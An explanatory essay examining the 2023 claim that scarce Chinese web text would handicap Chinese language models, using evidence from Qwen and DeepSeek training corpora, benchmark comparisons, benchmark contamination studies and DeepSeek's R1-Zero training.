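# How Qwen and DeepSeek models undercut the Chinese training-data handicap claim

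## The claim as it stood in 2023

In 2023, in the months after OpenAI's ChatGPT set off a rush to build chatbots in China, many commentators argued that scarce, closed-off and censored Chinese web text holds back language models built there. This handicap claim sounded reasonable at the time, and parts of it still do. Yet Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen family of language models, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models share its name, went on to train models on as much text as leading American open models, or nearly as much. In December 2025, Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reported that Chinese models seemed to have caught up with their global counterparts or even pulled ahead.

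### Tokens, training and Common Crawl

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. Qwen's tokenizer, for example, splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization". Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a glossary for users, gives the rule of thumb that one token is about 3 to 4 characters of English or 1.5 to 1.8 characters of Chinese. Developers measure their training text in tokens, so a trillion tokens is 3 to 4 trillion characters of English but fewer than 2 trillion characters of Chinese. The lower character count does not mean the Chinese text has less content, since a single Chinese character is often a whole word.

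Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in a huge body of text and adjusts its internal numbers when it predicts badly. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not learned to hold a conversation. Post-training then uses chosen examples and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. The handicap claim is mostly about pretraining, because that stage requires large amounts of web text.

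Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Common Crawl's list of corpora derived from the archive includes C4, which Google built in 2019, and RefinedWeb, which the institute TII built in 2023 for its Falcon models. Common Crawl acknowledges that the archive leans towards English. Anyone can use it, including developers in China.

### Why Chinese text looked scarce

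In February 2023 the Financial Times published a report headlined "Limited data sets a hurdle as China plays catch-up to ChatGPT". According to the passages in Language Log's *Vignettes of quality data impoverishment in the world of PRC AI*, analysts pointed to a lack of high-quality Chinese text, both online and in other data sets. The reporters compared OpenAI's GPT, trained on a vast amount of English text from papers, books, news and posts, with Ernie, a model from the Chinese search company Baidu. Baidu had trained Ernie primarily on Chinese text, plus English text from Wikipedia and Reddit.

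Xiao Fang, a journalist at the Chinese business outlet Jiemian, made a similar complaint. In an article partly translated in *China's ChatGPT Fever* (Zhang, 2023), Xiao wrote that the quality of Chinese web content had fallen for a decade because platforms rewarded whatever killed time and earned money. Xiao also cited a Peking University professor's statistic that, as of 2021, English accounted for 60.4% of the world's top 10 million websites and Chinese for 1.4%.

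The best-known version of the number appeared in May 2023 in The Economist's *Just how good can China get at generative AI?*, which put 56% of websites in English and 1.5% in Chinese. The magazine took its figures from W3Techs, a firm that surveys the technology behind websites. They agree with the 56.1% and 1.5% listed for 1 April 2023 in W3Techs' *Historical quarterly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. The professor's figures are identical to those for January 2021 in W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends*. The two sets of figures therefore come from the same data series at different dates and are not independent evidence.

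The W3Techs series is a poor measure of how much Chinese text exists because it counts websites, not pages or words, so a site with ten pages weighs as much as one with ten million. The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet (OBDILCI), a research group, also objects in *English@Web* that W3Techs samples only the most visited sites and assigns each a single language, so multilingual sites tend to be counted as English. OBDILCI estimates that English and Chinese have almost equal shares of web pages, but it bases this on a model rather than a count of pages across the whole web. Pimienta, Blanco and de Oliveira (2023) describe the model in *The method behind the unprecedented production of indicators*. It uses indirect indicators such as connected speakers, traffic and social network subscriptions. They put its margin of error at about 20%, though they did not calculate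 that figure statistically, and add that its raw results seem to favor Chinese slightly.

Two other estimates fall in between. The web-data company Dataprovider, in *What languages does the web speak?*, found that roughly a tenth of websites were in Chinese. OBDILCI's *Main Project* dates that crawl to January 2023 and puts its coverage at 99 million sites. Hot Air's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025) puts the Chinese share of Common Crawl, the archive that matters most here, at 5.2%.

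| Source | What it measures | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3Techs, April 2023 | Most visited websites, one language each | 56.1% | 1.5% |
| *What languages does the web speak?* | About 99 million websites | 51% | about 10% |
| OBDILCI | Pages, whole web (modeled) | 20.08% | 19.04% |
| OBDILCI | Pages on the million most visited sites | 21.77% | 2.77% |
| Hot Air | Content of Common Crawl | 43.2% | 5.2% |

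These shares don't measure how much Chinese text was available for training. Researchers in Beijing extracted 1.42 terabytes of Chinese text from Common Crawl alone and released it as CASIA-LM's *ChineseWebText*, with a cleaner subset of 600 gigabytes. The full set comes to roughly 260 to 320 billion tokens, assuming three bytes per Chinese character and Qwen's rule of thumb for characters per token. Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 on 375 billion tokens in 2021. So the Chinese part of one public archive was nearly enough for a large model of that generation, though far short of the trillions of tokens that Qwen and DeepSeek later used.

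The handicap claim also concerned apps. Yiqin Fu of Stanford University pointed out in The Economist's article that Chinese people reach the internet mainly through mobile super-apps such as WeChat and Weibo. Search engines do not index much of what people post there, and model builders have trouble collecting it. Complaints about these closed platforms predate ChatGPT. In October 2021, Fortune described Baidu's search engine as capturing only a "tiny slice" of what people publish online in China, and cited a Bloomberg report that Beijing would force Tencent and ByteDance to open up.

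Closed apps hide a great deal of Chinese writing from everyone except the companies that own them. American crawlers are shut out too, so closed apps cannot by themselves put a developer in Hangzhou behind one in San Francisco.

The remaining argument for the claim was about censorship. Stephen Roach, a Yale faculty member and former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia, argued in the South China Morning Post's *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy* that large language models depend on information and that state censorship leaves China with "small language models". Roach conceded that nobody can measure the effect precisely, and instead cited a survey by the advocacy group Freedom House. China scored 2 points out of 35 for freedom from limits on online content, against an average of 20 across 70 countries. That score measures how freely people can read and publish,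 so it is hard to use it to estimate how much training text is missing.

Roach also relied on draft rules of April 2023 under which the output of generative AI had to "embody core socialist values". Rui Ma, founder of the consulting firm Tech Buzz China, said in Semafor's *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT* that Chinese companies could not simply throw a product "out into the wild" as American ones could. This concern is separate from the training-data claim, because fear of what a chatbot might say can delay its launch or make it dull without removing anything from the pretraining corpus.

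There is good evidence that government control of media already influences models' answers through their training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this across six studies in *State media control influences large language models*. An accompanying analysis, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large web corpus to state-coordinated media. The share rose to 24% among documents with keywords about Communist Party plenums. A model trained on these documents may well give slanted answers about the party, but the findings don't suggest that it would be bad at algebra.

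### From scarce text to weak models

Nobody in 2023 seems to have written the inference out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. Little of the web is in Chinese, and closed apps and censors shrink what a developer can use.
2. So a developer in China has only a small corpus for pretraining.
3. A model with a small pretraining corpus is a weak model.
4. So models built in China will be weak.

It was reasonable to link corpus size to model quality. DeepMind had recently shown with its Chinchilla model that more training data may matter as much as a larger model. But the claim also depended on the inference that developers in China have small corpora because little of the web is in Chinese. That follows only if they train mainly on Chinese text. If they also use the English web, the scarcity of Chinese pages does not limit them to a small corpus.

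The economist Tyler Cowen raised this issue in January 2023, before most of the articles above appeared. In a short Marginal Revolution post, *Will Chinese LLMs be much worse?*, he wondered how good the "Chinese-language, censorship-passed body of training data" was, and whether Chinese developers would end up with much worse models or would "in essence anglicize most of what they learn". He also asked whether the authorities would allow English-language sources, Japanese accounts of the war with Japan, or academic journals. Cowen did not answer these questions, but the whole inference depends on the answers.

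The premise was a fair description at the time. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) reviewed 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022 and found that developers had trained most of them on Chinese-language sources. One prominent bilingual corpus, from the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, held 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text and only 300 gigabytes of English. But some developers had already broken this habit. The English version of ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a standard test of English comprehension, and in August 2022 a group including Tsinghua University and the startup Zhipu released a bilingual model, GLM-130B. Ding also told The Economist that Baidu had trained Ernie on lots of English data, which is slightly at odds with the Financial Times description, "primarily Chinese", although both can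 be true.

The inference is weaker still because a model can apply what it learns in one language to others. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did remarkably well on tasks in Chinese despite scarce Chinese training text. In February 2023 Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company's InstructGPT models followed instructions in other languages even though OpenAI had post-trained them almost exclusively on English. "We still don't know why," he added. If skills transfer from English to Chinese in an American model, they should also transfer in a Chinese one.

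The Economist suggested that a lack of data might explain why Wu Dao 2.0, which the Beijing academy announced in 2021, made so little impression. According to Ding and Xiao, however, Wu Dao 2.0 was a collection of separate models that the press had mistaken for a single one, and no paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model behind the headlines. Their review also points to a shortage of computing power rather than data. Huawei's PanGu team stopped training a model of some 200 billion parameters after 40 billion tokens, a small fraction of the Chinese text in Common Crawl. In Asterisk's interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, one of the two reviewers also said that none of the 26 models had anything like InstructGPT, the post-training advance that led to ChatGPT.

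### Early dissent

Some people doubted the handicap claim from the start. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, wondered in a comment added to the February 2023 Jiemian translation whether the quality of discussion in a language would do much to determine the quality of its models, and had a hunch that it would not.

Marianne Lu, a Stanford undergraduate, published a fuller rebuttal in the South China Morning Post some time after October 2023, titled *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*. Lu argued that censorship constrains public-facing chatbots, while most of the economic and military value of AI lies in other uses, and that chips and the loss of top researchers to the United States would hold China back more. The article noted that the final rules of July 2023 had softened several provisions of the April draft, including some on training data,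 and that employees of Chinese technology companies did not find the regime especially burdensome.

I think would be the wrong register for a verdict here, but the record since has been kind to Lu on the main point.

[Correction: strike the one-sentence paragraph directly above, a drafting slip in the first person. The section continues from here.]

Lu's case is stronger on regulation than on training text. The main example, a Huawei system that monitors camera signals in coal mines, provides little evidence on whether developers can find enough text to train a general language model.

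A small test in early 2024, Nancy Yu's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, addressed that question more directly. Yu put seven political statements and several open-ended questions to four Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen and an early DeepSeek model. The test compared versions on Chinese platforms with versions on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site where fewer controls apply. Censorship narrowed the answers but did not ruin them, and the better models came close to ChatGPT on topics that weren't sensitive. The models also made some errors, such as when one version of Qwen, asked about the rule of law, produced the phrase "the rule of Frosty". The ranking is rough because Yu asked few questions and judged the answers personally. The paper is more useful for its account of how the censorship probably works, through post-training towards approved values and keyword filters on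 inputs and outputs. Both methods can work on a model whose pretraining corpus contains plenty that the party dislikes.

### A strong version and a narrow one

Commentators in 2023 often conflated two claims that need different evidence. The strong claim was that models built in China would be worse overall, as in Roach's phrase "small language models". The narrow claim was only that good Chinese-language text is scarce, so models learn less from it.

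The strong version fails if models built in China match American models of the same period on broad tests of mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge. Poor results would not confirm it, because a shortage of chips could also cause them. The fairest comparison is therefore between models with similar training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A Chinese model that matched American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, would still refute the strong version. But it would not show whether its developers could have achieved the same results with web text alone.

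High scores in English or mathematics are not evidence for or against the narrow version. Researchers can test it by giving the same model matched questions in Chinese and English, or by training two models that differ only in the amount of good Chinese text in their training data. If the model did equally well in both languages and the extra Chinese text brought no improvement, the narrow version would be hard to defend.

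One early result points the other way. Roach cited an assessment by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ChatGPT-3.5 produced far more false information in Chinese than in English. That fits the narrow version of the claim, though weaker post-training in Chinese could also explain it. But ChatGPT-3.5 is an American model, so the result doesn't fit well with a handicap peculiar to China. Researchers in China have continued to argue for the narrow version. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025), at Tsinghua University and the company OpenCSG, wrote that a scarcity of high-quality Chinese datasets often limits the performance of Chinese models. They had a reason to stress the shortage, because they were introducing a corpus meant to relieve it, partly with synthetic data (text written by a model). Even if they are right, a developer with access to the English web could still build a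 model that is excellent at most things but somewhat weaker on Chinese texts.

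## Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 in 2024

Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen1.5 on 3 trillion tokens of text, Qwen2 on 7 trillion and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3, then the leading family of American open-weight models, on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025). Qwen2.5's corpus was also 48 times as large as the 375 billion tokens Baidu used for ERNIE 3.0 in 2021. The second step of the handicap claim, that a developer in China has only a small corpus for pretraining, was no longer true of Alibaba.

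### An experiment with looser filters

Alibaba could have used more text for Qwen2 than it did. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Qwen team relaxed its quality threshold and got a corpus of 12 trillion tokens. The model trained on this corpus was not significantly better than the one trained on 7 trillion. Since more text also makes training more expensive, the team used 7 trillion tokens for its larger models and trained only the smallest, Qwen2-0.5B, on all 12 trillion.

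Alibaba had about 5 trillion tokens that it didn't think worth using on its larger models, so it was not held back by a lack of raw text. This is consistent with a shortage of good text, which a defender of the handicap claim could point out, but the shortage would apply to the whole multilingual corpus, and the result doesn't show that good Chinese text is especially scarce.

### How the team reached 18 trillion tokens

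The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes four changes the team made to its pipeline. Each makes the size of the corpus less dependent on the amount of Chinese on the web, some much more than others.

For Qwen2.5, the team used instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to filter the training data by scoring candidate samples on several dimensions. The team thought these scores were better than those of its previous filter because Qwen2 had been trained on a larger multilingual corpus, and that it could now keep more good text and discard more bad text in several languages. A filter like this lets a developer draw on good pages wherever they are, but it doesn't create any text, so it would not by itself be enough for a developer who had too little.

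The team also used Qwen2 models to sort the text by subject, then rebalanced it. It cut back e-commerce, social media and entertainment, which take up much of the web, and raised the share of science and technology. Much of what closed apps like WeChat and Weibo keep from crawlers is social media and entertainment, which Alibaba already had too much of. Some of the hidden text is surely more useful, such as the long essays people publish on WeChat, but the loss is probably smaller than the number of hidden pages suggests. Xiao Fang's complaint about Chinese web content that exists to kill time is also somewhat weaker, because a developer can leave much of that content out.

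The team then added the corpora it had built for two specialist models, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder. Source code looks much the same wherever its author lives, and its keywords are mostly English. Mathematics is less uniform because problems are stated in prose, but the equations carry over between languages. Adding code and mathematics can make a corpus much larger without more Chinese prose.

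Synthetic data departs furthest from the web. The general recipe is simple enough:

1. A developer gives an existing model a prompt, such as a topic, a passage or a math problem, and asks for a textbook explanation or a worked solution.
2. The developer repeats this a huge number of times with varied prompts.
3. A reward model, which is a separate model that scores the quality of an answer, rates the results.
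4. The developer discards the low scorers and adds the rest to the pretraining corpus.

For Qwen2.5, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct did the writing, and reward models filtered what they wrote.

Neither the size of the Chinese web nor WeChat's restrictions on outside access limit how much text a developer can generate this way, but the generating model's training data limits what that text can contain. The model can restate and combine information, and it can work through new problems whose answers someone can check, but it can't report events in a Gansu county that its training data didn't cover. The synthetic text may also have included little Chinese. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's new math-optimized AI models Qwen2-Math school other top LLMs*, the Qwen2-Math models mainly supported English, so the mathematics they generated for Qwen2.5 was probably mostly English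 too.

All of these changes came with the increase in token count, so it's impossible to tell how much of Qwen2.5's improvement came from using 18 trillion tokens and how much from using better ones. The 12-trillion-token experiment suggests that quantity alone may not have helped much.

### The 72B model against Llama-3-405B

The Qwen team compared its base model of 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with Meta's Llama-3-405B, which has 405 billion. Comparing base models is useful here because it excludes most differences in post-training.

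| Test | What it contains | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 58.1 | 61.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 62.1 | 53.8 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 59.1 | 61.0 |

Qwen leads by a lot on MATH and trails by 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro. The other two results are close enough that a different prompt format might reverse them. Qwen has less than a fifth of the parameters, and if it was trained on the full corpus, its training used only about a fifth of the compute, by the usual rough estimate (parameters times tokens). A data handicap ought to produce a worse model for the same compute, but Qwen was about as good with much less.

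The developer reported these numbers itself. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 86.06, 58.07 and 62.12 for the same model on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MATH. Those scores match after rounding, but they come from the same team and perhaps the same runs. DeepSeek later re-tested both models with its own set-up. The four tests are in English, so they provide little evidence for or against the narrow version of the claim.

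### Memorized math problems

Qwen's biggest lead is on MATH, but that result is also the least trustworthy. In reinforcement learning on math problems, a program normally checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, even when they assigned rewards at random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) puts the gain at 21.4 points. Random rewards shouldn't teach a model any mathematics, and Llama models gained little or nothing from them.

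Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the problems. They gave each model the first 60% of each problem and had it write the rest. A model that has never seen a problem is unlikely to guess the missing words exactly. The table gives the share of problems each model completed word for word.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
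|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, against 2.4% for Llama. Its recall vanishes on AIME 2025 and the newer LiveMathBench, which both appeared after Qwen2.5, and this is convincing evidence that older problems leaked into its training data. The leak was uneven, since Qwen barely recalled MinervaMath, which dates from 2022. The results also depend on how much of each problem is shown. Given 80% of the text, even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems, presumably because some endings are easy to guess.

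The Qwen team had filtered its training data for overlap with test questions, and The Decoder reported the same precaution for Qwen2-Math, but a lot evidently got through. Wu and colleagues point to GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems next to their solutions, and concede that removing all such copies from a large crawl is notoriously difficult.

To test Qwen on mathematics it could not have seen, they also wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps. On the 5-step and 10-step problems, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains, but correct rewards still did. Training with correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B past the best of 16 attempts it had made before this training, which Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never did. The researchers took this as indirect evidence that Qwen2.5 is better at mathematics than Llama 3.1 even without the leak.

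Other work mostly agrees about the leak. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that Qwen models scored about 58 to 60% on truncated MATH-500 problems but only 0 to 3% on AIME 2025. They had no consistent advantage on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, so a general ability to complete truncated text doesn't explain the result. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or the American open model OLMo. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 did well on two parts of a reasoning benchmark that showed no sign of leakage. Llama 3.1 also did well on them, so this helps little in ranking the two.

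The Qwen team does not appear to have replied. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a reply, and one of its co-authors works at the American branch of Alibaba's DAMO Academy. The researchers don't dispute that Qwen's math models may have memorized the tests, but they deny that memorization explains the gains from random rewards. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a model that already gets most answers right, so a strong model can improve whether or not it has memorized anything. They found similar gains in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and no such gains in the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. However, they also report that both the Llama model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, which makes the Llama result weaker evidence against the memorization explanation.

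Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations for the random-reward gains and treat the question as open. The word-for-word completions are evidence of memorization under any of the three.

It seems best to set aside Qwen's eight-point lead on MATH. Wu and colleagues audited models with 7 billion parameters, and the 72B model may have memorized more or less than those did, but its lead is weak evidence either way. Qwen nearly ties Llama on MMLU and trails it slightly on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval. Other old public tests may also have leaked, into Llama's training data as much as Qwen's. Even so, Qwen came much closer to a model more than five times its size than the strong version of the handicap claim predicted.

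MATH-500 is in English, so a Qwen model that can recite its problems must have been trained on at least some English mathematics.

### How much of the text was Chinese

Alibaba discloses the number of languages in Qwen's corpora, 29 for Qwen2.5, but not each language's share of the tokens, so outsiders have to rely mostly on indirect clues.

Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which relies mainly on the Qwen3 documentation, scores Alibaba zero on disclosing how it acquires data, which public datasets it uses, how it crawls the web and what it licenses. It credits the company for disclosing its corpus size and the sources of its synthetic data. The assessors also noted an apparent licensing deal with China Media Group, the state broadcaster, and a privacy policy that allows Alibaba to use de-identified content from Qwen Chat to improve its models. They could not establish whether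 Alibaba's other products supply text, which matters because closed platforms hold so much of it.

Some other Chinese developers have been more open about their training data. Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu and Tsinghua University trained more than 30 models on a corpus with four English tokens for every Chinese one (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024). Another Chinese-English corpus documented in 2024 held 743 billion English tokens, 555 billion Chinese tokens and 689 billion tokens of code. Chinese made up 28% of the total, or 43% without the code.

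The Zhipu experiments also give some idea of what a model can do when only a fifth of its text is Chinese. On MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese benchmark, the models did no better than chance until their training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell to about 2.2, after which they improved on both. The same threshold held for GSM8K, a set of English math word problems, and its Chinese translation. Du and colleagues inferred that models probably learn the two languages in very similar ways. They didn't vary the share of Chinese, so the experiments don't show how little would have been enough, but the 4:1 imbalance evidently didn't delay Chinese exam skills to a later stage of training.

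In August 2025 Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, gave a very different picture. He told a press conference that most domestic models now train on datasets that are more than 60% Chinese, and some on datasets that are up to 80% Chinese. The remarks appear in TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025), which draws on the state news agency Xinhua. In that account, Liu named no models and did not say whether the figure referred to pretraining or post-training, or to tokens or documents. He also had a policy to promote, and told the same audience that China had built more than 35,000 high-quality datasets and that data trades had reached nearly 4 billion yuan.

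If the 60% figure applied to Qwen2.5, its corpus would contain at least 10.8 trillion Chinese tokens, more than 30 times what the Beijing researchers extracted from Common Crawl for ChineseWebText. Books, licensed archives, Alibaba's own platforms and synthetic text could fill part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

It seems more likely that Liu meant most models by count. Chinese text may well dominate in smaller models for particular industries, as it did in most of the 26 early models that Ding and Xiao reviewed. The leading general models could still be trained largely on English and code, which is roughly what Cowen wondered in 2023. The two corpora from 2024 fit that view better than they fit Liu's figure, though neither is Qwen's.

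This dispute hardly matters for the strong version of the claim. If Liu's figure holds for the leading models, their developers found trillions of tokens of Chinese text that commentators in 2023 thought they would lack. If it doesn't, the developers made up the difference from other sources, mainly English. The dispute matters more for the narrow version, because a corpus with 10 trillion good Chinese tokens would be strong evidence against it.

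### Qwen3 and later models

In 2025 the Qwen team doubled the corpus again, to 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Trillions of the new tokens came from PDF-like documents that had never been ordinary web text. The team extracted the text with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images, and cleaned it up with Qwen2.5. The team also used Qwen2.5 and its math and code versions to generate trillions more tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code snippets across dozens of domains.

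Training had three stages. The models first trained on over 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic data, and finally on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents. To choose the data mixture, the team labeled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and safety, among other traits, and tested different combinations on small models.

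In the Qwen team's own tests, the base version of the flagship Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 87.8 on MMLU and 68.2 on MMLU-Pro. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, with nearly twice as many parameters, scored 85.2 and 63.9. On INCLUDE, a multilingual test of regional knowledge, both models scored about 73.5, despite Qwen3's broad language coverage.

Alibaba again used 36 trillion tokens to train Qwen3-Max, a closed model with a trillion parameters, according to *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max*. That appears to be the latest corpus total for a Qwen model. Language coverage has kept growing since, and Qwen lists support for 201 languages and dialects in the Qwen3.5 model card.

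## DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Alibaba reached 18 trillion tokens partly by having models write text. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 after training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost as many as Llama 3. It maintains that it deliberately added no synthetic data. If that is right, a developer in China could find enough text for a leading open model without generating any.

### The 14.8 trillion tokens

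The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives few details about where the model's training text came from. Most of it is in English and Chinese, but the report doesn't give the share of either. The team used a higher proportion of mathematics and code than for V2, the previous model, and added more text in other languages.

DeepSeek disclosed more about V3's training data in September 2025, in the peer-reviewed version of its paper on R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. In the supplement, Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) wrote that V3's pretraining text consisted only of plain web pages and e-books. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* still scores the company zero on disclosing how it acquires data, because this statement doesn't separate text that DeepSeek crawled itself from existing public datasets. The report also quotes a DeepSeek policy page that mentions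 datasets licensed from third parties. The licenses may cover some of the e-books, or the policy may describe other models.

### V3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 under one set-up

V3's test results are more informative than these statements. DeepSeek compared its own base model with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-405B, using the same tests and settings for all three. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token.

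| Test | What it contains | V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in English | 87.1 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 64.4 | 58.3 | 52.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 61.6 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions in English | 82.9 | 71.9 | 82.7 |
| C-Eval | Exam questions in Chinese | 90.1 | 89.2 | 72.5 |
| C3 | Reading comprehension in Chinese | 78.6 | 76.7 | 79.7 |

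Small leads in this table are weak evidence that one model is better than another. On MMLU-Pro, Llama scored 3.5 points higher than Qwen in the Qwen team's earlier tests but 5.5 points lower in DeepSeek's. DeepSeek scored the multiple-choice tests by checking which option the model assigned the highest probability, and a different format can evidently change a result by several points.

Even so, V3 matched or beat Llama on most of the tests, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. Llama scored clearly higher on RACE, a set of English reading exams (56.8 to 51.3 on the harder part). Like Qwen2.5's results, V3's overall results count against the strong version of the handicap claim.

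DeepSeek also measured how well each model predicts passages from the Pile, a large and mostly English collection of text. This is the test closest to pretraining. The score is the number of bits needed per byte of text, so lower is better. Llama scored 0.542, V3 0.548 and Qwen 0.638. V3 was almost as good at predicting this text as Llama, the leading American open model, which would be surprising if V3's developers had been short of English training data.

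On the Chinese benchmarks, Llama trailed V3 by 17.6 points on C-Eval, which tests knowledge with exam questions, but it was slightly ahead on C3 and within half a point on two other tests of reading and reference. This fits the idea that language skills carry over from one language to another more easily than facts do.

### English facts and Chinese facts

The same split is sharper in the chat models. SimpleQA is a set of factual questions in English, and Chinese SimpleQA is a separate set in Chinese.

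| Chat model | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 59.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.4 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 17.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.1 | 48.4 |

V3 trails GPT-4o by 13.3 points on English factual questions but leads it by 5.5 on Chinese ones. The later R1 paper reports a Chinese lead of 9.3 points. DeepSeek attributes this pattern mainly to its decision to assign more training tokens to Chinese knowledge. It also notes that V3 beat Qwen2.5 by 16.4 points in Chinese even though Qwen's corpus was about 20% larger. Corpus size is a poor guide to how many Chinese facts a model will learn, although Qwen2.5-72B is also a much smaller model than V3.

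These scores count against the expectation that Chinese developers would suffer most in Chinese. Whatever the limits of the Chinese web, DeepSeek found enough text for its model to answer more Chinese factual questions correctly than GPT-4o. But the scores don't refute the narrow version, because the questions in the two sets aren't matched. DeepSeek's explanation even gives the narrow version some support. If training on more Chinese text improves a model's recall of Chinese facts, a shortage of good Chinese text would significantly weaken that recall.

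There is some evidence that American developers have the bigger problem with quality. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary by merging the character sequences that appear most often in a sample of text, so a phrase that is common enough in the sample can become a single token. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the tokens of three or more Chinese characters in 23 models. Of these tokens, 46.6% came from pornography, online gambling and similar junk in GPT-4o's vocabulary, compared with 1.00% in Qwen2.5's and 0.17% in V3's. GPT-4o correctly explained 88% of the normal tokens in their test but only 44% of the junk ones.

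A vocabulary is indirect evidence, because a developer can build it from one sample and train the model on another. Still, the junk suggests that OpenAI had a good deal of Chinese text and filtered at least some of it badly. Developers who read Chinese are probably better placed to clean Chinese text.

### How R1-Zero learned to reason

DeepSeek's next models improved without a larger pretraining corpus. R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone. Guo and colleagues describe the procedure, which goes like this:

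1. The team starts from V3's base model, without first showing it any worked solutions.
2. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning first and its final answer at the end.
3. A program checks the answers by fixed rules. It compares a math answer with the known result, or runs a piece of code against test cases. Correct answers earn a reward, and so does keeping to the required format.
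4. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of 16.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, within limits on how far the model can move.
6. The model goes on to new questions, and the cycle repeats.

The comparison in step 4 uses a simple formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

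Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Leaving the format reward aside, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. So the method needs a base model that is right at least some of the time.

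R1-Zero was trained from V3's base model, and its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The training took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes through the question set, which implies about 208,000 distinct questions. Even at 400 tokens per question, the set would contain only about 83 million tokens, a negligible amount next to the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain V3. The improvement came from checking the model's own attempts at these problems, and the number of Chinese websites does not affect how many attempts a model can make.

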